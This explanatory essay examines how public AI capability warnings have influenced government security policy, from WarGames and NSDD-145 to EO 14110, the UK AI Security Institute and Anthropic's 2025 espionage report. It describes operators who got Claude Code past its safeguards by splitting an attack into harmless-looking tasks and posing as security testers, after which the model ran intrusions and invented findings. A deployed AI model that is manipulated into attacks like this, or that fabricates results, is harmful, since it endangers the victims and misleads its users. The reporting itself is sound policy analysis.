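# How public warnings about AI capabilities influence government security policy

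## What a capability warning is and how publicity can move a government

A capability warning is a public statement that an AI system can, or soon will, do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon. AI developers, scientists and government testing institutes have issued such warnings from time to time since about 2019, usually about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In February 2019 the American company OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text-generating program, citing the risk of misuse. In April 2026 its competitor Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview, and eight weeks later the US president signed an executive order on frontier models.

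In 2026, the warning may have led to the order, but officials had other sources of information in those eight weeks and other reasons to act. Political scientists have studied this kind of puzzle for decades in research on agenda-setting, the process by which some problems, and not others, get officials' attention.

The definition covers both claims that someone with access to the model can test today, such as "This model can break into networks," and forecasts, such as "Models will be able to do this within a year." It excludes anything officials hear only in private, and it applies regardless of motive. A company may profit from its own warning, which raises the questions of whether the warning is a costly signal (believable because making it would harm the company if it were untrue) and whether it serves regulatory capture (firms shaping rules for their own benefit).

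### Capability, briefing and publicity

An AI capability, private briefings about it, and publicity often reach a government within the same few weeks. The capability is what the system can do, whether or not anyone has announced it. In a private briefing, a company or testing institute tells officials what it has found, often earlier and in more detail than it tells the public. Publicity includes the announcement, press coverage, and questions from voters and legislators.

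Any of these can move a government without the others. An official who has read a confidential test result may start drafting policy before anything is published, while a minister may act because journalists keep asking about a result the minister has never seen. When they all happen together, publicity tends to get the credit because it is the only part outsiders can see. Isolating its effect means asking what the government would have done with the same capability and the same briefing but no public announcement.

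Unlike a briefing, publicity can plausibly reach people outside the small circle of briefed officials, including legislators and sometimes the head of government. It can also make inaction visible and give an official who already wanted a measure a new argument against colleagues who did not.

### Three accounts of how problems reach officials

John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three streams that run more or less independently: problems that officials think need action, proposals that specialists have worked out (often years earlier, for other purposes), and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which a measure can pass because a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon's examples included American health care around 1970. Medical costs were rising, the physician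 Paul Ellwood had a scheme for prepaid care, and the Nixon administration wanted a health initiative of its own. Congress passed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in 1973. On this account, a warning mainly affects the problem stream. It can open a policy window, but whoever has a proposal ready will largely decide what the resulting measure contains.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) is about focusing events, which are sudden, widely noticed events that draw officials and the public to a problem at the same time. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. A capability warning fits this model only loosely. It may reveal that harm is possible, but no harm has occurred. If the company briefs officials beforehand, they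 also learn of the problem before the public does.

Anthony Downs's "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972) describes how public attention to a problem rises and fades. At first, few people notice the problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is confident of a quick solution. Once people realise what a solution would cost, interest declines, and the problem enters a long period of occasional attention. Downs used the American environment as his example. He expected enthusiasm for clean air and water to fade once voters saw the cost, but he also observed that institutions founded at the peak of attention usually survive its decline. The Environmental Protection Agency, founded in 1970, has done so. If Downs is right, the timing of a government's response matters a good deal, because officials will have less public attention to support any measures they postpone.

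### Levels of effect and tests of cause

"The warning influenced policy" can mean at least four things. The warning may have won attention, such as hearings, speeches and questions to ministers. It may have led to an official act, such as an order, a statute or a signed agreement. It may have shaped what that act requires and of whom. Or it may have affected implementation, meaning what agencies and companies then did. Evidence of one effect is not evidence of the next. A crowded hearing shows only attention, and a government can sign an order in response to a warning but fill it with provisions that its officials had wanted for years.

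Four tests help with the causal part of the claim, at whichever level someone makes it:

- Timing. The act should come after the warning, and soon enough to be a response. It should not come so soon that officials must have written it beforehand.
- Text. The act should contain concerns, terms or thresholds that belong to the warning in particular, and ideally earlier drafts should lack them.
- Testimony. The people who took part should say that the warning moved them. It matters whether they were in the room, how long afterwards they spoke, and what they stood to gain.
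- Comparison. Something different should have happened where the warning was absent or took another form: in an earlier year, in another country, in another branch of the same government.

None of these four kinds of evidence is decisive. Officials leave their real reasons out of legal texts, participants misremember, and no two countries differ in only one respect. People cite timing most readily, but it is the weakest of the four because, given enough time, almost any act will follow almost any warning.

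### WarGames and NSDD-145

The case of the film *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June 1983, shows how the tests work and how a good story can go beyond the evidence. In the film, a teenager dials into the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistakes what he finds for a game, and nearly starts a nuclear war. Lawrence Lasker, one of its writers, had known the Reagans since childhood. He recalls in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that he arranged a screening through Nancy Reagan. The president saw the film at Camp David on 4 June.

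A few days later, at a White House meeting, Reagan recounted the plot. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In Kaplan's telling, the question led to memos and studies that resulted, 15 months later, in National Security Decision Directive 145.

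Reagan signed the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It created a steering group under the president's national security adviser to oversee the security of government computers and communications, and made the secretary of defense responsible for carrying out the policy. It also made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence and code-making agency, "national manager", with authority to examine government systems for weaknesses and approve security standards.

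Parts of the story are well supported. Mark Weinberg, then an assistant press secretary, watched the film with the president and confirms in the MEL Magazine history that Reagan later raised it with members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times (1991) also described the meeting, 25 years before Kaplan's article, though it put the meeting two days after the screening and Kaplan puts it four days after. The evidence for Vessey's reply is weaker, because the oral history takes it from Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, so the two versions amount to one source. Weinberg remembers Nancy Reagan asking "Could that really happen?" as soon as the film ended. Both Reagans may have asked the question, or the line may have moved from one scene to the other as people retold the story.

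The timing fits better than the 15-month gap suggests. A CIA routing sheet of 7 September 1983, filed with an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), records that Ken de Graffenreid of the National Security Council staff had convened a small working group. It first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after the screening. But its task was to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications, and the White House had already issued another telecommunications directive, NSDD-97, so officials were reworking this field anyway. The new element was computers, which the CIA officer who wrote the sheet said significantly changed the scope. If the film influenced the directive, its influence would most likely show in that addition.

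The text contains little evidence that the film influenced the directive. Neither the early draft nor the declassified part of the final directive mentions the film, a hacker playing games or an accidental war. The 1984 White House text attributes the danger mainly to the spread of microelectronics and to foreign intelligence services, and secondarily to terrorists and criminals. One provision does resemble the plot, in that the new bodies were to concentrate first on computers connected to telecommunications networks, which is how the teenager in the film gets in. But a directive that grew out of a telecommunications policy would probably have started there anyway.

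The drafting history counts against the simple version of the story. Internal notes of the CIA (1983), which continue into February 1984, show that the agency's deputy director persuaded the drafters to remove computer security. The NSA then produced a new draft which, a CIA official complained, contained "all the things we were against in the earlier version". If the president's question had made computers the main purpose of the drafting, one agency could hardly have kept them out for weeks or months. It is possible, since committees do sometimes lose track of a president's question, but Kaplan's account would not lead one to expect it.

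Bargaining between agencies explains much of the directive's content. In *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24* (the 1977 directive), the CIA objected that under the draft, the secretary of defense would draw up a security budget for the whole government and departments would lose the right to buy their own computers. In the final directive, the secretary only reviews the departments' budgets, and a clause specifies that the directive creates no new review of computer purchases. The NSA had written the draft that the working group received at its first meeting. This is the pattern Kingdon describes, in which a proposal exists before there is an occasion to adopt it.

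The testimony is mixed and mostly second-hand. Kaplan reports that Vessey's staff passed the president's question to Donald Latham, a former NSA official at the Pentagon, who answered quickly and later took charge of drafting the directive. If the question prompted Latham's work, it led directly to the directive. Weinberg insists that Reagan watched films for entertainment and not to have his thinking changed, but he is speaking of nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union and doesn't address computers.

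The best evidence for the film's influence is the contrast between the periods before and after it. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the research organisation RAND, advised the screenwriters. According to the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston in the MEL Magazine history, Ware had warned the Defense Department about computer intrusion for years, and the department had ignored him. The weakness and the private warnings had existed for years without a directive, and one followed after the film carried the same message to the president. The two periods also differ in other ways, since government offices were filling up with computers in the early 1980s.

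Bankston says that congressional committees working on the first federal anti-hacking provisions, in 1984, screened clips from *WarGames* in their hearings and treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. If so, the film's part in that legislation is easier to show than its part in NSDD-145, because legislators used it in their own proceedings. According to the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, a House subcommittee published a report on computer security in April 1984. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found the directive in line with the main thrust of the subcommittee's recommendations. The idea of including computers in the directive cannot have come from the subcommittee's report, however, because they were already in the draft of September 1983.

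On this record, the film certainly got the president's attention. It probably added urgency to a revision that the NSA and the National Security Council staff wanted for their own reasons. The claim that the film caused the directive rests on an anecdote and the timing of events, and nothing links the directive's main provisions to the film.

In October 1986, the bodies set up under the directive issued the NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which is hard to reconcile with the oral history's claim that privacy concerns kept the directive's main committee from ever forming. By then, Representative Jack Brooks of Texas had called the directive "one of the most ill-advised" that any president had issued, as CAFE's *The Basement of the White House* recounts. He led Congress to pass the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Under that law,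 as EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* explains, a civilian standards agency kept responsibility for unclassified government computers and the NSA could give only technical assistance. The directive had lost its most contested provision a little over three years after Reagan signed it.

### Should policy wait for a demonstration?

Latham could answer Reagan's question within a week because he already knew how insecure the computers were. Officials who hear that a new AI model is dangerous often know less, because the developer may be the only one who has tested it. This problem motivates a recent argument about what kind of evidence should influence security policy.

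Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, argue that governments should base security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities rather than deployment. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if it is not yet on sale, whereas labour policy can wait for effects on wages and employment. The researchers rate specific predicted dates as the least reliable sort of signal, but they still want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be far worse than building test facilities too early.

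A claim that a model can already do something dangerous should prompt action, provided that someone other than the developer can check it. Checking requires pre-release access, which means letting a government test a model before it reaches customers or partners. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department, do this testing. A warning about what models will do next year is a reason to prepare, but a weaker reason to restrict anything now.

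Even a sound demonstration does not determine what a government should do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a new capability may or may not shift the balance between attackers and defenders, depending on practical obstacles that a laboratory test does not capture. They also advise against "trip wires", thresholds that trigger a fixed response, because such thresholds are hard to define in advance and experts dispute their significance when a model crosses them. They added, in early 2026 before the Mythos announcement, that AI systems had already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy.

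Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) criticize forecasting more sharply in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that governments rank risks by likelihood and then prepare for those at the top of the list, which fails when nobody can estimate the likelihoods. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations for it did not cover the symptomless transmission of COVID-19. Commitments of the form "if a model can do X, then we do Y" avoid some of this problem. But developers publish different thresholds, outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one, and disagreement about whether it has can block action when it is most needed.

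Mengesha and colleagues propose instead that governments ask which powers would be useful across many possible crises, and build those first. They warn that without some such procedure, governments risk reacting to whichever risk is salient at the moment. A well-publicised warning gives a risk that salience. The method is at an early stage. Mengesha and colleagues have rated 13 of the 65 powers on their list, each at most twice, and they offer the ranking only as an illustration.

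## The extinction warnings of 2023 and Executive Order 14110

The first well-known capability warning from an AI developer had very little effect on governments. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, but released only a much smaller version, about 8% of the size according to MIT Technology Review. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the announcement, justified withholding the full version by citing the danger that people would use such programs to write fake news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was the right one. The company also conceded that GPT-2 produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, even on familiar subjects, and that other researchers could reproduce the work.

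Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that academics in the field reacted largely negatively and that some accused OpenAI of seeking media hype. The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator* collected critics' jokes, including one from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, who noted that every new human can also spread fake news and asked whether people should stop making babies. Others, including the digital rights group EFF, objected that journalists had seen the results before researchers had. OpenAI also had defenders, and The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers should consider misuse before they publish. In May 2019, the company began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time. It released the full model that November and said it had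 found no strong evidence of misuse.

In Washington, the warning helped get OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, a seat at a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 13 June 2019, though the hearing was mostly about other matters. The chairman's opening statement in *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence Manipulated Media and "Deepfakes"* (Schiff, 2019) began with Russian interference in the 2016 election. *Lawmakers say doctored videos pose national security threat* (Associated Press, 2019) noted that an altered video of the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, had circulated a few weeks earlier. The Register (2019) pointed out that whoever made the video had not used AI. This crude fake of someone the legislators knew did more to set the hearing's agenda than the sophisticated program whose full version OpenAI had withheld.

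In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019) told the committee that OpenAI did not know how to gather systematic evidence about the threat. He asked for government standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and for "a bench of talent inside government" to assess progress in areas that matter to national security. The government did not build that bench for another four years. On 26 June, Clark again argued for attention to AI in written testimony to the House Science Committee. That December, Congress passed an annual defence act that required an intelligence report on foreign use of deepfakes and listed "machine-generated text" among the technologies to assess. That listing may be the closest American law came to addressing GPT-2.

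### The sequence of 2023

In 2023 the warnings became more frequent and came from more people. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but no government did.

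On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability. His written statement, *Oversight of AI*, described existing models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines", so the request was mainly about what later models might do.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May. In a single sentence, the signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was weak as a capability warning because it named no dangerous ability, date or measure for a government to adopt. Its force came from its signatories, who included Altman, Bengio, the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

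Amodei gave a more specific warning on 25 July, to the subcommittee that had heard Altman. He said that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts, and that chatbots could already supply some of the knowledge a would-be attacker lacks, though incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from recent progress, he saw a substantial risk that they could supply all of it within two to three years.

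President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. Two days later, the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration acknowledging that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Much of the order covered matters that none of the people behind the warnings had asked for, so its timing alone may make the warnings look more effective than they were. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracked the order, counted 150 requirements in *By the Numbers*, many of them about matters such as workers, visas, civil rights and the government's own use of AI. The warnings bear mainly on section 4, which deals with safety and security, and the histories of two of its provisions can be traced.

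### The reporting duty

Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report to the government when they were training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model". *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines this as a broadly trained model that has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against such use.

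Nobody can be sure before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster at that threshold, running at its maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

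Companies had to report their security measures, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. They did not need permission to train or release a model, so the requirements were much weaker than the licence Altman had proposed or the pause demanded in the March letter. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the reporting threshold, and no publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order.

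The number probably came from *Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, on how a government might define the models it wants to regulate. An appendix gives 10^26 operations as an example of a simple cut-off. The drafters could have arrived at the number another way, since it is round, it was just above the computation used to train the models of the time, and others were discussing similar figures. But the paper shows that specialists were circulating a version of the proposal at least three months before the order.

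The list of tests has a clearer origin. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report their test results on biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. On 21 July, the White House had published voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that covered nearly the same four subjects in the same order. This was four days before Amodei's testimony, so the testimony can't have put biological weapons on the list. Anthropic may well have told officials the same things privately while they negotiated the commitments. If so, the private briefing helped shape the list, and the hearing mainly informed the public.

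Public warnings more plausibly influenced the order's reference to self-replication. Few people outside a small research community had treated self-replication as a security question before March 2023, when OpenAI disclosed that an outside group had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. The order's references to self-replication and to models that evade human control are the parts of its text closest to the fears behind the extinction statement. But the pause letter and the extinction statement, which were that spring's most prominent public calls for action, did not propose the order's reporting duty.

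### Screening synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Some suppliers check for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying, but others do not. Section 4.4 of the order directed the White House science office to write a framework for such screening within 180 days. Federal agencies that fund life sciences research then had another 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. As justification, the order cited the risk of misuse of synthetic DNA, "which could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area".

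The best-known public evidence for that claim in 2023 was a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which three groups of three or four people, made up of instructors and students without scientific training, had one hour to see whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four viruses, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and indicated where an order might escape screening. They also suggested hiring a laboratory for work a novice couldn't do. Two groups used well-known tricks to get past occasional refusals, and the third met none.

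The exercise showed that the chatbots' safeguards were poor, but it is much weaker evidence that the chatbots made anyone more dangerous. No group used only an ordinary search engine, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots added. The students could also search the web on their own devices, and they had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics. Nobody attempted any laboratory work, which is much of the difficulty. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise without detailed records, and they concede that chatbots could not yet reliably lead a non-expert to a pandemic, mostly because no suitable virus was publicly known. In January 2024, after the order, RAND published a more careful comparison, in which teams planning a biological attack with a chatbot did no better than teams using only the internet.

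Kevin Esvelt, a coauthor of the paper, was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which develops screening for DNA orders. This interest, visible on the paper's first page, is relevant to how much weight an official should have given the exercise, though it does not make the recommendation wrong.

The order's text gives little reason to think the exercise was the source of its DNA screening rule. Soice and colleagues recommended universal screening, but by the paper's own account biosecurity specialists had wanted that since 2006, and the US health department had issued voluntary guidance on it in 2010. Their more distinctive ideas were to remove the most dangerous biology papers from AI training data and to have contract laboratories sequence the samples customers send them. Neither appears in section 4.4. The closest provision is section 4.7, which told agencies to check whether their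 own published data could help someone build biological weapons, including by training an AI system. The DNA rule therefore seems to fit Kingdon's account of how an old proposal gets attached to a new problem. Fear of AI gave the rule's supporters an opportunity to advance it, and if the exercise added to that fear, it helped them without shaping the rule.

### Britain: from the Downing Street meeting to the AI Security Institute

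On 24 May 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street. The government's statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed, language that British ministers had hardly used before. After the extinction statement appeared the following week, Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully. On 7 June, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

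The government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, the body that would later test the companies' models, on 24 April. This was a month before Sunak met the company heads, so the meeting did not prompt its creation. The taskforce's main purpose then was to give Britain its own AI capability and to help businesses and public services adopt the technology. A policy paper of 29 March had promised a "pro-innovation" approach with no new regulator.

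Between April and the autumn, the taskforce's purpose changed. On 12 June, Sunak said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. A few days later he appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in a newspaper essay in April for slowing the race to build "God-like AI". By September the taskforce was called the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to test models for dangerous capabilities. In November, at Bletchley, it became the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government gave it its present name, the AI Security Institute, and narrowed its work to security risks, away from questions such as bias.

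The evidence that the warnings influenced policy is stronger in Britain than in Washington. The money came before the meeting, but the change of purpose followed within weeks, in the direction the signatories wanted, and the prime minister linked his response to the extinction statement. The main difficulty is separating the effect of the public statement from that of the private meeting, since several of the same people were behind both. Sunak also had another motive, because hosting the first summit gave Britain, which had left the European Union three years earlier, a leading part in a field that American companies dominated. That could explain the summit, and perhaps some of the institute's prominence, but it doesn't explain as well why the government chose catastrophic risk as the subject.

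UK AISI is also close to what Clark asked Congress for in 2019, a group of specialists inside government who measure what AI systems can do. By 2023 Clark was a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the institute tests, and Amodei had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

### Other explanations

Much the same people had warned governments in 2019 and accomplished little. Part of the difference must be ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 and which, by a common estimate, had 100 million users within about two months. For most of 2019, officials could not try the full GPT-2, and the smaller versions came as code for researchers. In 2023, officials, constituents and journalists could all type questions into a chatbot at home. Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff who oversaw the order, told reporters that Biden had seen faked images of himself and heard cloned voices.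 He added that while at Camp David the president had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which gave him more to worry about. As with *WarGames*, we can learn from the anecdote what caught a president's attention, but almost nothing about who wrote the provisions.

ChatGPT's popularity could explain why the order was issued and why it has sections on fraud, jobs and faked images. It does less to explain why developers had to report tests for biological weapons risks and self-replication, since few users would have thought of either. Someone had to link the chatbot to those dangers, and public warnings were one way to do that.

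Earlier work inside the White House is a second rival explanation. The Federal Register text presents the order as building on earlier measures, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration published in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It also names the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary standards that Congress had commissioned and that appeared in January 2023. These documents account for much of the order's concern with discrimination and responsible use. On security, Vice President Kamala Harris had summoned the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company on 4 May, before either Altman's testimony or the extinction statement. The pause letter had come out by then, so public warnings may still have influenced officials, but officials were already acting before the later warnings.

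Jason Matheny, chief executive of the think tank RAND, had worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Matheny (2023) named AI-designed biological weapons as a threat in testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March, two weeks before the pause letter and more than four months before Amodei's appearance. In April, FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reported that he told senators that using large models to develop cyber and biological weapons "poses grave risks". His colleague Alstott (2023) presented RAND's recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*.

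RAND also helped draft the order, though the extent of its role is disputed. In a letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, the Republican senator Ted Cruz cites reporting by Politico that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz adds that the order includes all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony. His letter is partisan, written two months before an election, and in it he also accuses the administration of planning censorship. Even if he is right about the six recommendations, that doesn't show that the testimony influenced the order. The hearing took place less than six weeks before Biden signed, when much of the long order must already have been drafted. Alstott was more likely repeating recommendations that RAND had already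 given the White House privately.

Cruz's letter notes that RAND received $16 million in one year for work on AI risks from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy also funded the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Matheny sat on the trust that oversees the company. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced similar links to Ben Buchanan, a White House AI adviser whose university centre Open Philanthropy had funded almost entirely. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all ethics rules and answered only to the president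 and senior White House staff. The article focuses on how Matheny hired Buchanan and who funded their former centre. Its main policy example is the restriction of chip exports to China rather than the order, and it concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

These links raise the possibility of regulatory capture but don't establish it. They do show that Kingdon's separate streams were not very separate here, since the same small group of people warned the public about the problem, briefed officials in private, and had a proposal ready. Officials would probably have received much the same text from RAND if nobody had signed the extinction statement, so it is hard to credit the public warnings with the content of section 4. It is less clear that a president would have made time for the proposal without them. Almost everyone had heard of ChatGPT, and many people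 had heard its makers mention extinction, which probably made strong security provisions easier to include and harder to leave out.

### Revocation

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. A note in the U.S. Code lists it among the orders that Executive Order 14148 cancelled. On 23 January he signed another order directing his advisers to review every policy and regulation that agencies had adopted under Biden's order (Federal Register, 2025).

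The reporting duty did not last. The administration had based it on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that this choice stirred some controversy. The White House announced in January 2024 that it had begun to compel reports. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that September but had not completed it when Biden left office. In November 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) described information sharing between AI laboratories and the federal government as voluntary.

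DNA screening did somewhat better. The White House science office issued a screening framework in April 2024. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it, but his AI Action Plan that July kept the central idea that institutions with federal research money should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. This is unsurprising, since the policy predated the fear of chatbots and had supporters in both parties.

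The testing bodies survived, which is consistent with Downs's view that institutions founded at a peak of public attention tend to last. In November 2023, the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute to do much of the work on testing that the order required. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it CAISI in June 2025. The institute had access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements with the companies, so revoking the order did not end that access.

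The 10^26 threshold survived too, but in state law rather than federal policy. California adopted it in September 2025 to define a frontier model in Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. Trump's 2026 order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, relied instead on a classified test of cyber capabilities.

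## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group working for the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Because the report described attacks with real victims, it was closer to one of Birkland's focusing events than the warnings of 2019 and 2023, which were mostly about what AI systems might do. But Anthropic did not name the victims, and the public account of the campaign comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

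Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and states that the company detected it in mid-September. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs with little supervision. Human operators chose the targets and built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks, none of which looked harmful on its own. They got Claude to carry out these tasks by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude then surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen credentials and sorted the extracted data by intelligence value. Most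 of the software it used was freely available.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. It based the figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not show the calculation. Anthropic applied the figure to "tactical" work in the full report, but to the whole campaign in a shorter post published the same day. Those claims differ because people chose the targets and built the attack software, which probably mattered more than their share of the tasks suggests. According to the post, people also had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points in each intrusion. They decided, for example, when to move from surveying a network to breaking into it.

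Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as secret. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's shorter post at first said that Claude had sent thousands of requests per second. A correction the next day changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate at least a hundred times lower.

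### What outsiders could check

Security professionals complained that they could do little with the report. Reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses or file signatures that other defenders can look for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, a University of Melbourne commentary, notes that Anthropic published none. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". A BleepingComputer article, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, says Anthropic had not answered the news site's requests for technical information and quotes a researcher, Daniel Card, who dismissed the report as "marketing guff". Others questioned how autonomous the operation had been, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over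 claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave part of the answer a month later in testimony before Congress. The transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), includes his written statement that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI developers. The public and most defenders could not see these indicators. The critics were right that they could not check the story, though this is not evidence that it was false.

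Graham also gave the reasons for blaming China, which the November report had left out. He cited technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location. He also said that the targets matched the known targets of Chinese state hackers, and that the operators kept to Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and to China's national holidays. The network evidence is probably the strongest, but Anthropic has not published it. Working hours are weaker evidence because several countries share China's time zone. The holidays are puzzling because Graham's written statement puts the first confirmed attacks no more than two weeks before mid-September, and China had no nationwide public holiday that year between early June and 1 October. Anthropic may have had a longer record of the accounts, but Graham did not say so.

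The other witnesses made Anthropic's account more plausible but did not confirm it. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, testified that government-backed hackers had begun to experiment with malicious software that uses language models to write or disguise its own code. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers at finding flaws in a live network. Both men relied on Anthropic's account when they discussed the campaign. Graham's testimony was under oath, unlike a corporate report, but no government official testified, so nobody at the hearing could say from independent knowledge whether the attribution was right.

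### Murphy and LeCun

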